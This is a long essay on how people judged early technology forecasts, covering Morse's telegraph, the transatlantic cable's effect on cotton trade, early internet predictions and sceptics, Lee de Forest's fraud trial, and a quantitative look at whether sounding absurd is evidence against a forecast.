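Nobody has built a telegraph that reaches the dead in the years since the petition. Morse had been able to explain what carried his messages and to send one whenever a visitor asked, but the petitioners admitted that nobody had found the cause of the raps. They also proposed no particular experiment, so it is hard to see what result would have persuaded them they were wrong.

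Tallmadge did make one good point in his protest to a newspaper. He wrote that if the whole thing was a delusion, there was all the more need to investigate it and show that it was. A small public inquiry might have been worth the money even to a senator who thought spirits very unlikely. But this is a reason to test a strange claim rather than to believe it.

### Who would pay to use it

The trial settled the feasibility claim for lines on land. The adoption claim was harder to judge, and here the mistakes were less funny.

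Morse included a revenue forecast in his letter to Ferris. He supposed that a merchant in New York wanted to order 25 bales of cotton and 300 barrels of pork from New Orleans. The order would take 36 signs, three minutes and $2.88, whereas the same business took at least four or five weeks by mail. A single wire between the two cities, carrying twelve signs a minute for 18 hours a day, would bring in over $1,000 a day if customers filled all 18 hours. Morse had no data on demand, but he was sure that the line would be in constant use.

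After the trial, Morse wanted the government to own the system, and he and his partners offered to sell it for $100,000. Johnson, who had proposed the mesmeric experiments, was now Postmaster General and responsible for the line, so the decision depended heavily on him. He reported that no rate of postage he could charge would make the line's revenues cover its costs. Congress paid $8,000 for the upkeep of the existing line but did not buy the system.

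Johnson's reasons were quite different from his jokes of 1843. He now had experience of a working line, which, according to the US Postal Service, opened to the public on 1 April 1845 at a deliberately low price and had few users. He thought the telegraph would lose money, but he expected it to have large consequences. By the end of that year he was calling it vastly superior to anything else ever devised for spreading news, and he wanted the government to keep control of it whether or not it was profitable.

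He was probably right about the line he ran and wrong about the business as a whole. Washington and Baltimore are only about forty miles apart, so a train could carry the same news on the same day. Morse had based his forecast on a distance of 1,500 miles, over which a telegram would save weeks. Demand for a short line was therefore weak evidence of the demand for long ones. Private companies then built the network, and within a decade America had some 20,000 miles of line. Morse's son blamed Congress for missing its chance to buy, since buying the lines later would have cost many millions.

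### Peace, war and the price of cotton

The grandest forecasts were about the telegraph's consequences. Morse told Ferris in 1842 that anything that helped the different parts of the human family to communicate, if guided by sound moral principles, would promote the best interests of mankind. When he joined a project in the 1850s to lay a telegraph cable under the Atlantic, he hoped it would eliminate war.

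Others were just as hopeful when ships finished laying a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland in August 1858. President James Buchanan, answering a message from Queen Victoria, prayed that the cable would be a bond of perpetual peace between their countries. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick went further in a book about the telegraph published that year. They thought old prejudices and hostilities could not possibly survive now that all nations could exchange thoughts.

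The cable failed within weeks. Morse, who had left the project after an earlier attempt broke down, had predicted that it would. He judged the engineering better than most people did, but this did not make him better at predicting how the cable would affect international politics.

A lasting transatlantic cable began working on 28 July 1866. By then Americans had fought a civil war, though telegraph lines had linked North and South for years beforehand. France and Prussia both had telegraphs when they went to war in 1870. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since 1858, which fits Buchanan's narrower hope. But they had not fought for more than forty years before that either, so it is hard to attribute much of the peace to the cable.

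People at the time could have doubted the forecast of peace without knowing anything about electricity. The first uses Ferris gave for the telegraph included warning of hostile fleets and armies and bringing troops together quickly. Fast messages can help generals win a war as well as help diplomats settle a dispute, so anyone who predicted peace from the speed of communication alone had to explain why the help to diplomats would matter more.

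The economic consequences are easier to measure. Cotton was the most important good traded between the United States and Britain, and merchants who bought it in New York had to guess what British mills would pay when the shipment reached Liverpool. *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (LSE Business Review, 2018) gives an example from before the transatlantic cable. On 30 September, the price in Liverpool jumped because the mills wanted more cotton, but the price in New York didn't respond that day because nobody there knew about the change in demand.

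For *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), Steinwender collected daily cotton prices, shipments and news reports from one year before the 1866 cable to one year after it. The cable cut the time news took to cross the Atlantic from 7 to 15 days by steamship to one day. The gap between prices in New York and Liverpool became smaller and steadier. Average exports rose and varied more from day to day, because merchants could now send more cotton when the mills needed it.

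Steinwender estimates that the smaller price gap was equivalent to abolishing a tariff of about 7%. The total gain was worth about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. Roughly three-quarters of that gain came from the steadier price gap, as merchants matched shipments to demand more closely within the year, and the rest from increased trade.

Comparing just the two years could be misleading, since the Civil War had just ended and cotton supplies were still irregular. Steinwender therefore looked at other changes in the speed of news. Prices in the two markets moved closer together when ships happened to cross quickly in the years before the cable, and moved apart whenever the cable temporarily broke down. This makes it much more likely that faster news caused the change. The estimate covers only one product over a short period, and it leaves out slower effects, such as the later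 growth of cotton futures trading, which would make the gain larger.

An 8% gain in the largest export trade of the time is a lot for one cable, though far less than an end to war. It is close to what Morse had in mind when he imagined a merchant ordering cotton by wire.

### What separated believers from doubters

Most of the recorded doubters of the telegraph were congressmen, officials and bystanders, rather than the people who knew most about electricity. Even Alfred Vail's father, Judge Vail, doubted that it was practical until his son sent a message across the family's factory in January 1838. The French Academy of Sciences, by contrast, received it enthusiastically that year. In September 1842 a committee of the American Institute in New York, which included several professors of chemistry, examined the machine and recommended it for an award.

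The doubters could have learned more without scientific training. Ferris, a fellow congressman, had asked Morse to explain the principles to him. More than seven weeks before Johnson made his joke, the House had ordered 5,000 extra copies of Ferris's report, which described the magnets, the British lines and the 33 miles of wire. The telegraph sounded absurd to people who had not looked into it. The report would have told them most of what they were missing, whereas the petitioners of 1854 had no such document to offer.

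Knowing the science helped less in judging when a harder version would work. In August 1843, before he had a working line on land, Morse told the Treasury that a telegraph on his plan could "with certainty" cross the Atlantic. He was right, but it took 23 years and several broken cables. Steinwender notes that in 1866, after ten years of setbacks, it was still unclear whether the technology would ever succeed.

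## What people said about the internet before and as it arrived

Several writers described something like the internet to a general audience long before anyone could build it. But readers at the time had little reason to expect these particular ideas to come true.

### Four early descriptions

In 1898 Mark Twain published a short story, "From the 'London Times' of 1904", about a device called the telelectroscope, which uses the world's telephone lines to let people see and hear what is happening anywhere. A man awaiting execution for murder passes the time in his cell by calling up distant places, and his supposed victim turns up alive in a crowd in Peking. The idea wasn't wholly Twain's, since he based the victim on Jan Szczepanik, a real inventor who was working on such a device. Twain was right that people would watch and talk to each other across the world over a telephone network, but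 he did not foresee that they would also use it to store and search for information.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and talk through plates that carry sound and pictures. The main character knows several thousand people, lectures to an audience that stays at home, and dislikes meeting anyone in person. Forster foresaw video calls and remote lectures, and perhaps some of the loneliness. But his Machine also supplies everybody's air and food, and they die when it breaks down.

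Murray Leinster came closest to describing the actual equipment in "A Logic Named Joe" (1946). Homes in the story have a "logic", a machine with a keyboard and screen that connects to distant stores of data and provides news, weather, telephone calls and business records. A factory fault in one logic makes the whole system answer any question, including how to get away with murder, until a repairman unplugs that logic. Leinster's users look things up but don't publish anything, so he missed most of what people now put online for each other.

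The telephone has a similar history. According to Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied old forecasts about the telephone and found that people used the word throughout the nineteenth century for something they could imagine but not build.

The fourth description was a forecast rather than a story. J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published it in April 1968, and Gizmodo's *How We Imagined the Internet Before the Internet Even Existed* prints long extracts. They expected a "network of networks" whose users would form communities based on common interests instead of location. Each user would have an OLIVER, a program that kept track of their friends and purchases and dealt with minor matters for them. They also thought that people would seldom make a telephone call or a purely business trip, that life online would be happier,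 and that unemployment would disappear. Business travel instead grew for decades, and unemployment still exists.

They were more careful about the effect on society. They said it would be good or bad depending mainly on whether being online was a privilege or a right, and that the network might widen the gap in opportunities if only a favoured few had access.

Readers in 1968 could have checked some of the grounds for this forecast. Taylor was running the Pentagon office that was about to pay for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, and Licklider had run the office earlier. They were partly extrapolating from a computer-aided meeting that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had held. The ARPANET made its first connection in 1969.

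Twain, Forster and Leinster offered no such evidence. A reader in 1950 could also have read Twain's story about an engineer who wakes up in King Arthur's England, Forster's about an omnibus that runs to heaven and Leinster's about parallel worlds that spill into one another. People today single out the three writers' stories about networks because they know how things turned out.

### Paul Baran and the telephone company

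In the early 1960s, experts denied that something like the internet could work. Paul Baran, the engineer they disbelieved, gave his account in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990).

In 1959 Baran joined RAND, a research organisation that worked mostly for the US Air Force. He worried that a nuclear attack would destroy the long-distance telephone network, and with it the president's ability to give orders. A country that feared losing its ability to respond might be tempted to fire first. Baran therefore wanted a network that would still work after an attack, so that leaders would not feel they had to fire first.

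Baran's design had no centre. Each node was linked to its neighbours, and he found that about three times the minimum number of links was enough to keep nearly all the surviving nodes connected after an attack. The network would split every message into blocks of 1,024 bits (ones and zeros), each block carrying the information needed to reach its destination. Each node would pass a block on by whatever route was working, so blocks from the same message might travel by different routes. The British computer scientist Donald Davies independently had the same idea and named it packet switching.

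The scheme depended on digital signals. A voice on an old telephone line picked up noise and distortion at every stage, so AT&T, which ran the American long-distance network, never sent a call through more than five switches. A digital node reads the ones and zeros and sends out a clean copy, so a message can pass through many nodes without getting worse.

Some of the people Baran briefed told him that since nobody had done it, it probably wouldn't work. This is close to a pure case of the absurdity heuristic, and it gave him no specific objection to answer. He found it more useful when people gave reasons. When some doubted that blocks could find their own way through the network, he and his colleagues simulated it on a computer and showed that nodes starting with no information soon learned where the others were. Others said that every node would need a huge computer, so he designed one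 on paper and showed that the cost could be reasonable. His answers grew into eleven volumes, which RAND released in 1964. By then, he said, AT&T was the only major opponent left.

Baran remembered telling a room of AT&T engineers that a switch could open before the traffic had come out at the far end of the country. As his colleagues shook their heads, one of the older men began, "Son, this is how a telephone works." The digital engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, understood Baran easily, but the headquarters staff thought those engineers impractical. Whether people believed him depended heavily on which field they knew. Similarly, experts on existing products tend to misjudge a new one that draws on another field.

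AT&T also had a commercial reason to be sceptical. After an exasperating session, its executive Jack Osterman told Baran that the network couldn't possibly work, and that if it did, he was "damned if we are going to allow creation of a competitor to ourselves". Because Osterman would have opposed the network even if it worked, his claim that it couldn't is weak evidence. The account is Baran's, and he wasn't neutral either and was recalling events from about 25 to 30 years earlier.

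The immediate reason that nobody built the network was Baran's own decision to shelve it, rather than AT&T's disbelief. RAND recommended the network to the Air Force in 1965, and a review committee approved it the following year. The Pentagon then gave the job to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran thought knew almost nothing about digital technology. He and a friend who influenced the funding agreed to shelve the project because a botched attempt would let detractors say it couldn't be done. Wired blames obstacles at both AT&T and the Pentagon for the delay.

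Baran had made a similar mistake himself. His first job after leaving college in 1949 was at the company building the first commercial computer in the United States. Over lunch, some older engineers estimated how many machines it could sell. They started with the three orders they thought it had, added a few more, doubled the total, and got only about a dozen. Programming even a simple problem took a roomful of people, so they couldn't see who else would want a computer. Baran saw no flaw in their reasoning and left for a firm that sold televisions. He later said that the arrival of programming languages was one of the things that proved him wrong.

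### What the doubters of the 1990s denied

By 1995 the internet clearly worked. According to Book and Frontani, the number of servers in the United States had grown from 130 to 100,000 in two years. People now quote the doubters of the 1990s more often than they quote AT&T's engineers, but those doubters mostly questioned who would use the internet and what it would change. Their mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a technology nobody has built yet is feasible.

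The Independent's *Bill Gates tried to explain to David Letterman* recounts Gates's appearance on Letterman's television show on 27 November 1995. Letterman asked Gates why he would ever need to connect to the internet. He responded to the news that people could now hear a baseball game on a computer by asking about radio. Gates said that the difference was that you could listen whenever you wanted, and Letterman replied, "Do tape recorders ring a bell?"

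Letterman was right that each use already had an equivalent, but he judged the uses one at a time, and much of the internet's value came from having them all in the same place. Gates gave a better answer when he said that Letterman could find people who shared his interest in cigars and racing cars. Licklider and Taylor had predicted this use in 1968. Letterman turned it into a joke about a chat room for troubled loners. He was a comedian, though, and nobody knows what odds he would have given on the internet's success.

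Gates himself doubted that adoption would be fast. *Bill's Excellent Adventures* (December, 1995) quotes his forecast that homes were unlikely to have the full "information highway" for at least a decade. That was a decent guess, since YouTube relied on fast home connections and opened in 2005. Gates also described a pocket-sized device that would receive messages and display maps, and Quartz counts that forecast among the successes of the period.

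The astronomer Clifford Stoll had long experience of the internet when *Newsweek* published his essay "The Internet? Bah!" on 27 February 1995 (Poynter, 2015). According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), he had connected to the ARPANET not long after building his first computer in 1976, and he still went online every day.

Stoll based his argument on what he had seen. He had spent 15 minutes looking online for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar without finding it. When a candidate in a rich New York county put all his policy papers on a bulletin board, fewer than 30 voters logged in. Stoll's local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet did in a month, and there was no trustworthy way to send money online. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet.

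These observations may all have been fair in 1995, but Stoll didn't ask which of the faults would last. Bad searches and unsafe payments were problems that people could get rich by solving. In his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published the same year, he also predicted that video on demand would "remain a dream" and that obscurity would protect people's privacy. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) lists both predictions among his failures.

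Stoll was right about some things. Computers have not replaced competent teachers, and his complaint that "when most everyone shouts, few listen" could describe social media. In a remark preserved in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*, he doubted that working from home would replace offices, and most office workers kept commuting for another 25 years. Book and Frontani quote his lines about newspapers, teachers and government, along with some newspaper reports, and conclude that "the journalists were wrong". That conclusion is too sweeping, especially since one of the newspapers, the *Washington Post*, had said only that the information superhighway "may or may not" transform anything, and that any transformation was years or perhaps decades away.

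People have also made Stoll sound more foolish than he was. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* says he predicted that the internet would die after 1996 and that hardware and software would stop improving in the mid-1990s. Neither prediction appears in the essay, which the same page reprints in full. Stoll later admitted he was wrong, and explained that he had been arguing against the many commentators who said the internet would solve everyone's problems.

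Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, the technology that connects computers in offices, came closer to a feasibility claim. In the magazine *InfoWorld* of 4 December 1995, he predicted that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He knew it worked but doubted that it could keep working as more people joined. Elon University records that he gave eleven reasons. One was that the network kept getting overloaded and customers' flat-rate payments wouldn't bring in enough money to expand it. He also expected that in January investors would lose patience with the losses. The 1995 Blog (2015) also lists security breaches and demand for online video.

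Network World's *Was Bob a year too early?* (1997) gave one reason to doubt Bob Metcalfe's forecast that the internet would collapse. The internet was a collection of separate service providers, so some might fail badly without bringing down the rest. Metcalfe had promised to eat his column if he was wrong, and in April 1997 he did so in front of about 1,000 people at a conference. He described this to network engineers in *Eating My Collapse Column* (1997), where he said that they had been lucky in 1996 and that he still thought huge failures were possible.

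Metcalfe's forecast didn't sound absurd, and he knew far more about networks than most of his readers. His forecast shows that expertise and a detailed mechanism don't guarantee a correct prediction. But he gave a date, so everyone could see that he was wrong.

### Krugman and the fax machine

In a June 1998 article about why most economists' predictions are wrong, published in the technology magazine *Red Herring*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the growth of the internet would slow drastically. He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

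Econlib (2014) quotes Krugman's reasoning. "Metcalfe's law", named after the same Robert Metcalfe, says that the number of possible connections in a network rises with the square of the number of users. A network of 10 people has 45 possible pairs, and one of 100 people has 4,950, about a hundred times as many. Krugman said the flaw was that "most people have nothing to say to each other!" He was right that not all possible connections are valuable, but most users need only a few people worth talking to, or a few things worth reading. The number of internet users worldwide grew from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005.

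Krugman later said he had written the fax line for the hundredth anniversary of the *New York Times Magazine*, in a piece meant to provoke thought. Snopes found that he had written such a piece, but in 1996, and that the line wasn't in it. The line came from *Red Herring*, where he presented it as a prediction.

Some readers doubted even then that Krugman meant the line literally. In *RE*, a message to a mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000) found it extraordinary, because Cisco, a maker of network equipment, was probably worth more on the stock market than the whole fax industry. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in his reply, also titled *RE*, thought that Krugman was allowing himself "a little hyperbole". Bostrom's comparison was weaker than it looked, because share prices reflect what investors expect to happen, and Cisco's shares lost most of their value over the next two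 years.

Productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, is a better measure of economic effect. Krugman also predicted in 1998 that productivity growth would drop sharply that year and that the strong figure for 1997 would prove to be a blip. Growth did not drop (Econlib, 2010), and Krugman has since admitted that he was wrong to doubt the productivity boom. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and by nearly 3% a year over roughly the next decade.

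This doesn't settle how much the internet contributed. Part of the boom came from making better computer chips and from shops and warehouses using computers to manage their stock, some of which would have happened without the internet. The boom faded around 2005, when growth fell back to about its old rate. The figures also leave out most of the benefit of free services such as online maps. Krugman's comparison with the fax machine was badly wrong, but a milder claim, that the internet would not permanently speed up economic growth, has proved much more accurate.

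### What the enthusiasts promised

The enthusiasts made mistakes too, although people quote theirs less often. In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and campaigner for online freedom, issued *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in response to a new American law against indecent material online. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," and said they had no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear.

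Barlow was partly saying what ought to happen, which later events could not refute. But his claim about enforcement was factual, and it has not held up. The US Supreme Court struck down the main indecency rules in 1997, so Barlow's side won that dispute through the courts of the government he was addressing. China went on to block foreign websites on a huge scale, and European regulators have fined internet companies billions of euros.

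Others expected states to weaken more generally. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued that people would move their wealth online, where tax collectors could not reach it. Rich countries still collect about the same share of national income in tax as they did then. Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1997 that children twenty years later would not know what nationalism was. The political scientist Pool, who studied forecasts about the telephone, made a similar mistake in 1968, before the internet existed, when he predicted that nationalism would be waning by 2018. The presenter on Connecticut Public (2019) called that prediction "way off the mark".

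These forecasts repeat the hope of the 1850s that the telegraph would end war. Both overlook that cheap communication helps nationalists organise at home as well as helping people make friends abroad. Gates avoided choosing between such effects. December notes that Gates expected the information highway both to promote a world culture and to strengthen cultural diversity, so almost any outcome would have fitted his forecast.

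Enthusiasts were more accurate when they predicted how many people would use the internet. Book and Frontani found that most predictions had no clear date, but a few had both a date and a number. The table compares those few with later estimates from the International Telecommunication Union and the US Census Bureau.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Vinton Cerf, 1992: 100 million American users by the end of the decade, and tens of millions abroad | About 100 million Americans at the end of 1999, but well over 100 million people abroad |
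| Cerf, 1994: 300 million users worldwide by the end of the decade | Nearly 300 million at the end of 1999, and about 400 million a year later |
| Negroponte: one billion users by 2000 | About 400 million at the end of 2000; one billion in about 2005 |
| Dave Chalk: 5% of retail purchases online by the end of the decade | Under 1% in the United States in late 1999; 5% in about 2012 |

Cerf, one of the internet's designers, was very accurate. Chalk, a technology commentator, deliberately kept his forecast low and said the internet would never replace shopping trips. His figure for online sales at the end of the decade was still several times too high, so Stoll's remark about the mall was a better guide to the next five years than Chalk's forecast. Stoll's scepticism about online shopping looks much worse over twenty years.

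The engineer Bob Smith told *Wired* that he couldn't imagine life in 2015 without the global network, and that living without it would be like living without electricity. He was right about adoption, but he also wrongly predicted that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent feature of life by then.

In 1999 investors were betting their own money on forecasts about the internet. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, rose by about 86% that year, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, was worth about $8 billion when its shares began trading in November 1999. It went bankrupt in July 2001, although buying groceries online later became ordinary. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% and took about ten years to recover. Investors were broadly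 right that people would shop online, but many lost money because they misjudged when this would happen and which companies would profit. People now often compare the crash with investment in AI.

### The Elon University database

Somebody had a reason to remember each of the examples so far. Elon University compiled a broader collection, the *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, in 2003 with money from Pew Research. It holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995.

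The researchers spent a month choosing 200 "Internet personalities" of the period and eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers, magazines and search engines. They also recorded other people's predictions from those years, and sorted all the predictions by topic and by the speaker's background. Elon University says Gates and Negroponte are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions, and warns that journalists may have misreported some statements.

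The researchers didn't mark any of the predictions in the database as accurate or inaccurate, because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them. Book and Frontani had made the same choice in 2002, in a smaller study of 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, mostly because the predictions were too vague to test.

Book and Frontani sorted the internet predictions by type, using a scheme Pool developed for 186 predictions about the telephone. One type covers how people will use the technology, another covers how widespread use will change society, a third covers both, and a fourth covers everything else. The internet predictions focused somewhat more on use and less on social change than the telephone predictions, but the difference was not significant. The scheme has no separate type for predictions about whether the technology will work.

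The collection does give some sense of the mood at the time. In 2004 Elon University asked experts about several possible developments over the next ten years, and compared its questions with what people had said in 1990–95. In most of the earlier commentary it examined, people expected the internet to widen social networks and increase civic involvement, but they also tended to expect attacks on computer networks and more surveillance by governments and companies. In 1995 Eric Schmidt, then a technology executive at Sun Microsystems, warned that a criminal with a gun might attack one person, whereas one with a computer network could attack a million at once.

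The published record from the early 1990s includes many people who took the internet very seriously, so it doesn't support the idea that nearly everybody laughed at it. But the record is selective, because the researchers started with people who were already prominent in discussions of the internet, and those who thought the subject too silly to discuss left few predictions to find. The database of 4,200 forecasts also doesn't record how absurd each one sounded at the time or whether it came true, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for absurdity.

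## Whether sounding absurd is evidence

Cave Johnson mocked Morse's telegraph by comparing it to mesmerism, and some of the people Baran briefed doubted his network because nobody had built one. Both technologies worked. But rejecting forecasts that sound absurd could be wrong in these two famous cases and still be right most of the time, so we can't tell from them alone whether absurdity is a bad guide.

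### When the heuristic misleads

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when people think about the future, they rely far too much on the absurdity heuristic, which is to reject claims that sound absurd. He grants that the heuristic often works, since most objects don't fall upwards and eggs don't unscramble themselves, so anyone who rejects such claims on sight will rarely go wrong. But he describes three situations in which it becomes a bias.

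Yudkowsky says that when we know the laws that apply, a calculation based on them should "strictly override" the feeling that a claim is absurd. For example, a short calculation shows that a helium balloon should rise, even though this seems to break the rule that things fall. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium less than 0.2, so a party balloon that holds 14 litres can lift about 14 grams, several times the weight of its rubber.

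Another case is when more abstract evidence, such as statistics, contradicts the familiar picture. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that spending more on medicine than people already do doesn't improve their health. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the studies behind this claim, but someone who rejects them just because "medicine cures" hasn't found a flaw in them.

The heuristic also fails when what seems normal changes over the period of the forecast, which Yudkowsky thinks usually happens over fifty years. He doesn't conclude that anything can happen, since no surprise of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. One commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. The revised law still rules out a perpetual motion machine.

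Another commenter suggested that people trust the heuristic anyway because abstract reasoning seems more prone to errors and overconfidence. That worry is sensible for some forecasts. Anyone can weigh a litre of helium, but a forecast about society in fifty years may depend on ten separate steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. The forecast might still come true for some other reason, but a chain of reasoning like that shouldn't strictly override anything.

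### Lee de Forest and the Atlantic

Yudkowsky illustrates the bias with Lee de Forest, an American radio inventor tried in 1913. Yudkowsky says that de Forest's accusers charged him with selling stock in "an impossible endeavor". They complained that he had promised to send the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years, and that such "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" had persuaded the public to buy shares. Engineers sent a voice across the Atlantic less than two years after the trial.

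The quotation appears in de Forest's memoir, *Father of Radio* (1950). He attributes the words to the prosecutor, Robert Stephenson, and says Stephenson also held up an Audion, de Forest's vacuum tube for detecting and amplifying signals, and told the jury it was worthless. De Forest was writing 37 years later about a man who had tried to send him to prison, so the wording may not be exact.

The government's case against Lee de Forest was mostly about money. The Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912) reported that the indictment accused him and his colleagues of falsely telling investors that their companies paid dividends out of commercial profits, and of making false statements about the commercial value of the radio telephone.

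The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) summarises Stephenson's opening speech without mentioning the Atlantic. Stephenson said the stock rose to $30 a share when the promoters announced that the Navy's battleships would carry the company's telephones around the world. The Navy found the telephones useless and dropped them. According to Stephenson, the promoters kept claiming that business was flourishing, and paid 12% dividends with money from selling more shares.

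The historical record supports much of this. Lewis (1991) found in *Empire of the Air* that the promoters sold $1,507,505 of stock, but only $345,694, about 23%, reached the companies. De Forest knew about at least one deception. The company's Chicago station supposedly received a message from Paris and relayed it to a Milwaukee newspaper, but the message came from a telegraph station four blocks from the newspaper. In a letter signed "Yours for the rocks", De Forest also told an assistant to stay close to a possible investor and get his $1,500 "if you have to live with him".

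Early on January 1, 1914, the jury acquitted de Forest and his lawyer, Samuel Darby. It convicted three other promoters, according to the website United States Early Radio History, although Lewis names only two. De Forest thought the jurors had acquitted him because they believed he was honest, and that the evidence about the Audion had hardly impressed them.

De Forest was right that speech could cross the Atlantic by wireless, though AT&T sent it rather than his own company. *By Wireless 'Phone from Arlington to Paris* (The Electrical Experimenter, 1915) reported that in October 1915 two AT&T engineers at the Eiffel Tower heard a colleague near Washington say "Hello" and "Good-bye". They could only listen, and only for a few seconds at a time, because the French army needed the tower. AT&T had bought rights to De Forest's Audion, which according to Lewis he did not understand, and improved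 it.

A newspaper reader in 1913 who dismissed de Forest's forecast as absurd would have been wrong about whether voices would soon cross the ocean, but would have kept their savings by not buying his shares. Yudkowsky suspects that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it could be a sign of cheating. A stranger who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but if he says the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold in return for your wallet, you have a practical reason to be suspicious.

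Investors also had better reasons to be suspicious than how strange the claims about radio sounded. United States Early Radio History describes stock fraud as extensive among radio companies in the 1900s. In 1904 the magazine *The Electrical Age* warned that there was no reason to believe any American radio company was even remotely profitable. The high rate of fraud was a reason to be suspicious of de Forest's shares, but it was only weak evidence about whether radio could carry a voice across the Atlantic.

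A year earlier, Stephenson had prosecuted another wireless telephone inventor, Archie Frederick Collins, before the same judge. The New York Times headline was *Say Wireless Had a Wire* (1912). Collins got three years in prison for his part in what the Wall Street Journal's *Wireless Telephone Sentences* (1913) called a "bogus system". Anyone judging how much to trust a strange claim about wireless in 1913 has to count Collins as well as de Forest, Yudkowsky's example.

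### Counting the failures

A commenter on *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* made the same objection. He agreed that the heuristic would do terribly on things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but called these "a highly self-selected sample". He thought the heuristic would do a fair bit better than chance over all the predictions people made in 1900.

Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people had laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces the remark to his book *Broca's Brain*. Sagan meant that although some geniuses were laughed at, it doesn't follow that everyone people laugh at is a genius. The remark isn't evidence of how often the laughter is justified, especially since Bozo wanted people to laugh.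 Columbus is also an awkward example, because the experts who doubted him were right that Asia was too far away to reach by sailing west. He survived because he reached the Americas first.

In the earlier invented example, 60% of the true forecasts and 90% of the false ones sounded absurd, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Suppose those shares stay the same, but only 50 of 1,000 forecasts come true.

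| | Sounded absurd | Sounded sensible | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Failed | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Share that came true | 3.4% | 17.4% | 5% |

A forecast that sounds absurd has a 3.4% chance of coming true, compared with 5% for a forecast chosen without regard to how it sounds.

That is a small change, and good evidence about the technology can easily outweigh it. Suppose an inventor offers a demonstration that would succeed for 80% of true forecasts and 4% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. If it succeeds, the odds that an absurd-sounding forecast is true rise from 30:855 to 600:855, or a probability of about 41%, compared with about 51% for a forecast not sorted by whether it sounds absurd. Absurdity still matters a little, but it isn't a good reason to reject the forecast without watching the demonstration.

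A second demonstration of equal strength would raise the probability from 41% to 93% if it was independent of the first. Ten newspapers that print the same press release count as roughly one piece of evidence. The strength of a demonstration also depends on how easily someone could fake it, so a message supposedly from Paris that really came from four blocks away should have had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

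The real figures depend on what people are forecasting, how far ahead, and what makes the forecast sound absurd. A forecast that is merely unfamiliar might have a ratio close to 1. A forecast of a perpetual motion machine contradicts a law that physicists have tested for well over a century. If that forecast has a ratio of one in a million, a demonstration with a ratio of 20 is still much more likely to be a trick than a discovery.

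### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky says that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over all the possibilities, such as 50% each for yes and no. He says people would have done better to say "I don't know".

To test this, we can score forecasters with the logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose ten forecasts sound absurd and one comes true. Somebody who gave each a 10% chance gave the actual set of results a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%. Somebody who gave each a 1% chance gave it 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.9%, and somebody who gave each a 50% chance gave it about 0.1%.

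One of Yudkowsky's commenters used a similar example to show that calling things absurd is risky. A forecaster gave each of ten forecasts a 1% chance when the right answer was 10%, and one came true. On that one, the forecaster scored ten times worse than if they had said 10%, which far outweighed the gain on the other nine. But they still scored about nine times better overall than a forecaster who kept saying "I don't know".

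With long lists of forecasts it is easier to take logarithms and add them up than to multiply probabilities. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the penalty is −log₂ *p*. Saying 50% always costs 1 point. Saying 1% costs 6.64 points if the forecast comes true and only about 0.014 if it fails. If a share *f* of the forecasts come true, the average penalty for saying 1% is therefore

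6.64*f* + 0.014(1 − *f*)

This is more than 1 only if *f* is more than about 15%. Somebody who says 0.1% scores worse than somebody who says "I don't know" if more than about 10% of the forecasts come true. The table gives the same comparison for other answers, and the average penalty if 3.4% of absurd-sounding forecasts come true, as in the invented example.

| Probability stated | Loses to 50% if more than this share come true | Average penalty if 3.4% come true |
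|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1.00 |
| 5% | 22% | 0.218 |
| 3.4% | 20% | 0.214 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.239 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.339 |
| 0% | any at all | infinite |

So on yes-or-no questions, Yudkowsky's claim is true only if a surprisingly large share of absurd-sounding forecasts came true, or if people who called them absurd meant that they had no chance of coming true. He does say that the heuristic "ruled out" what happened. If that means it gave a probability of zero, a single forecast that came true makes it infinitely worse than a guess.

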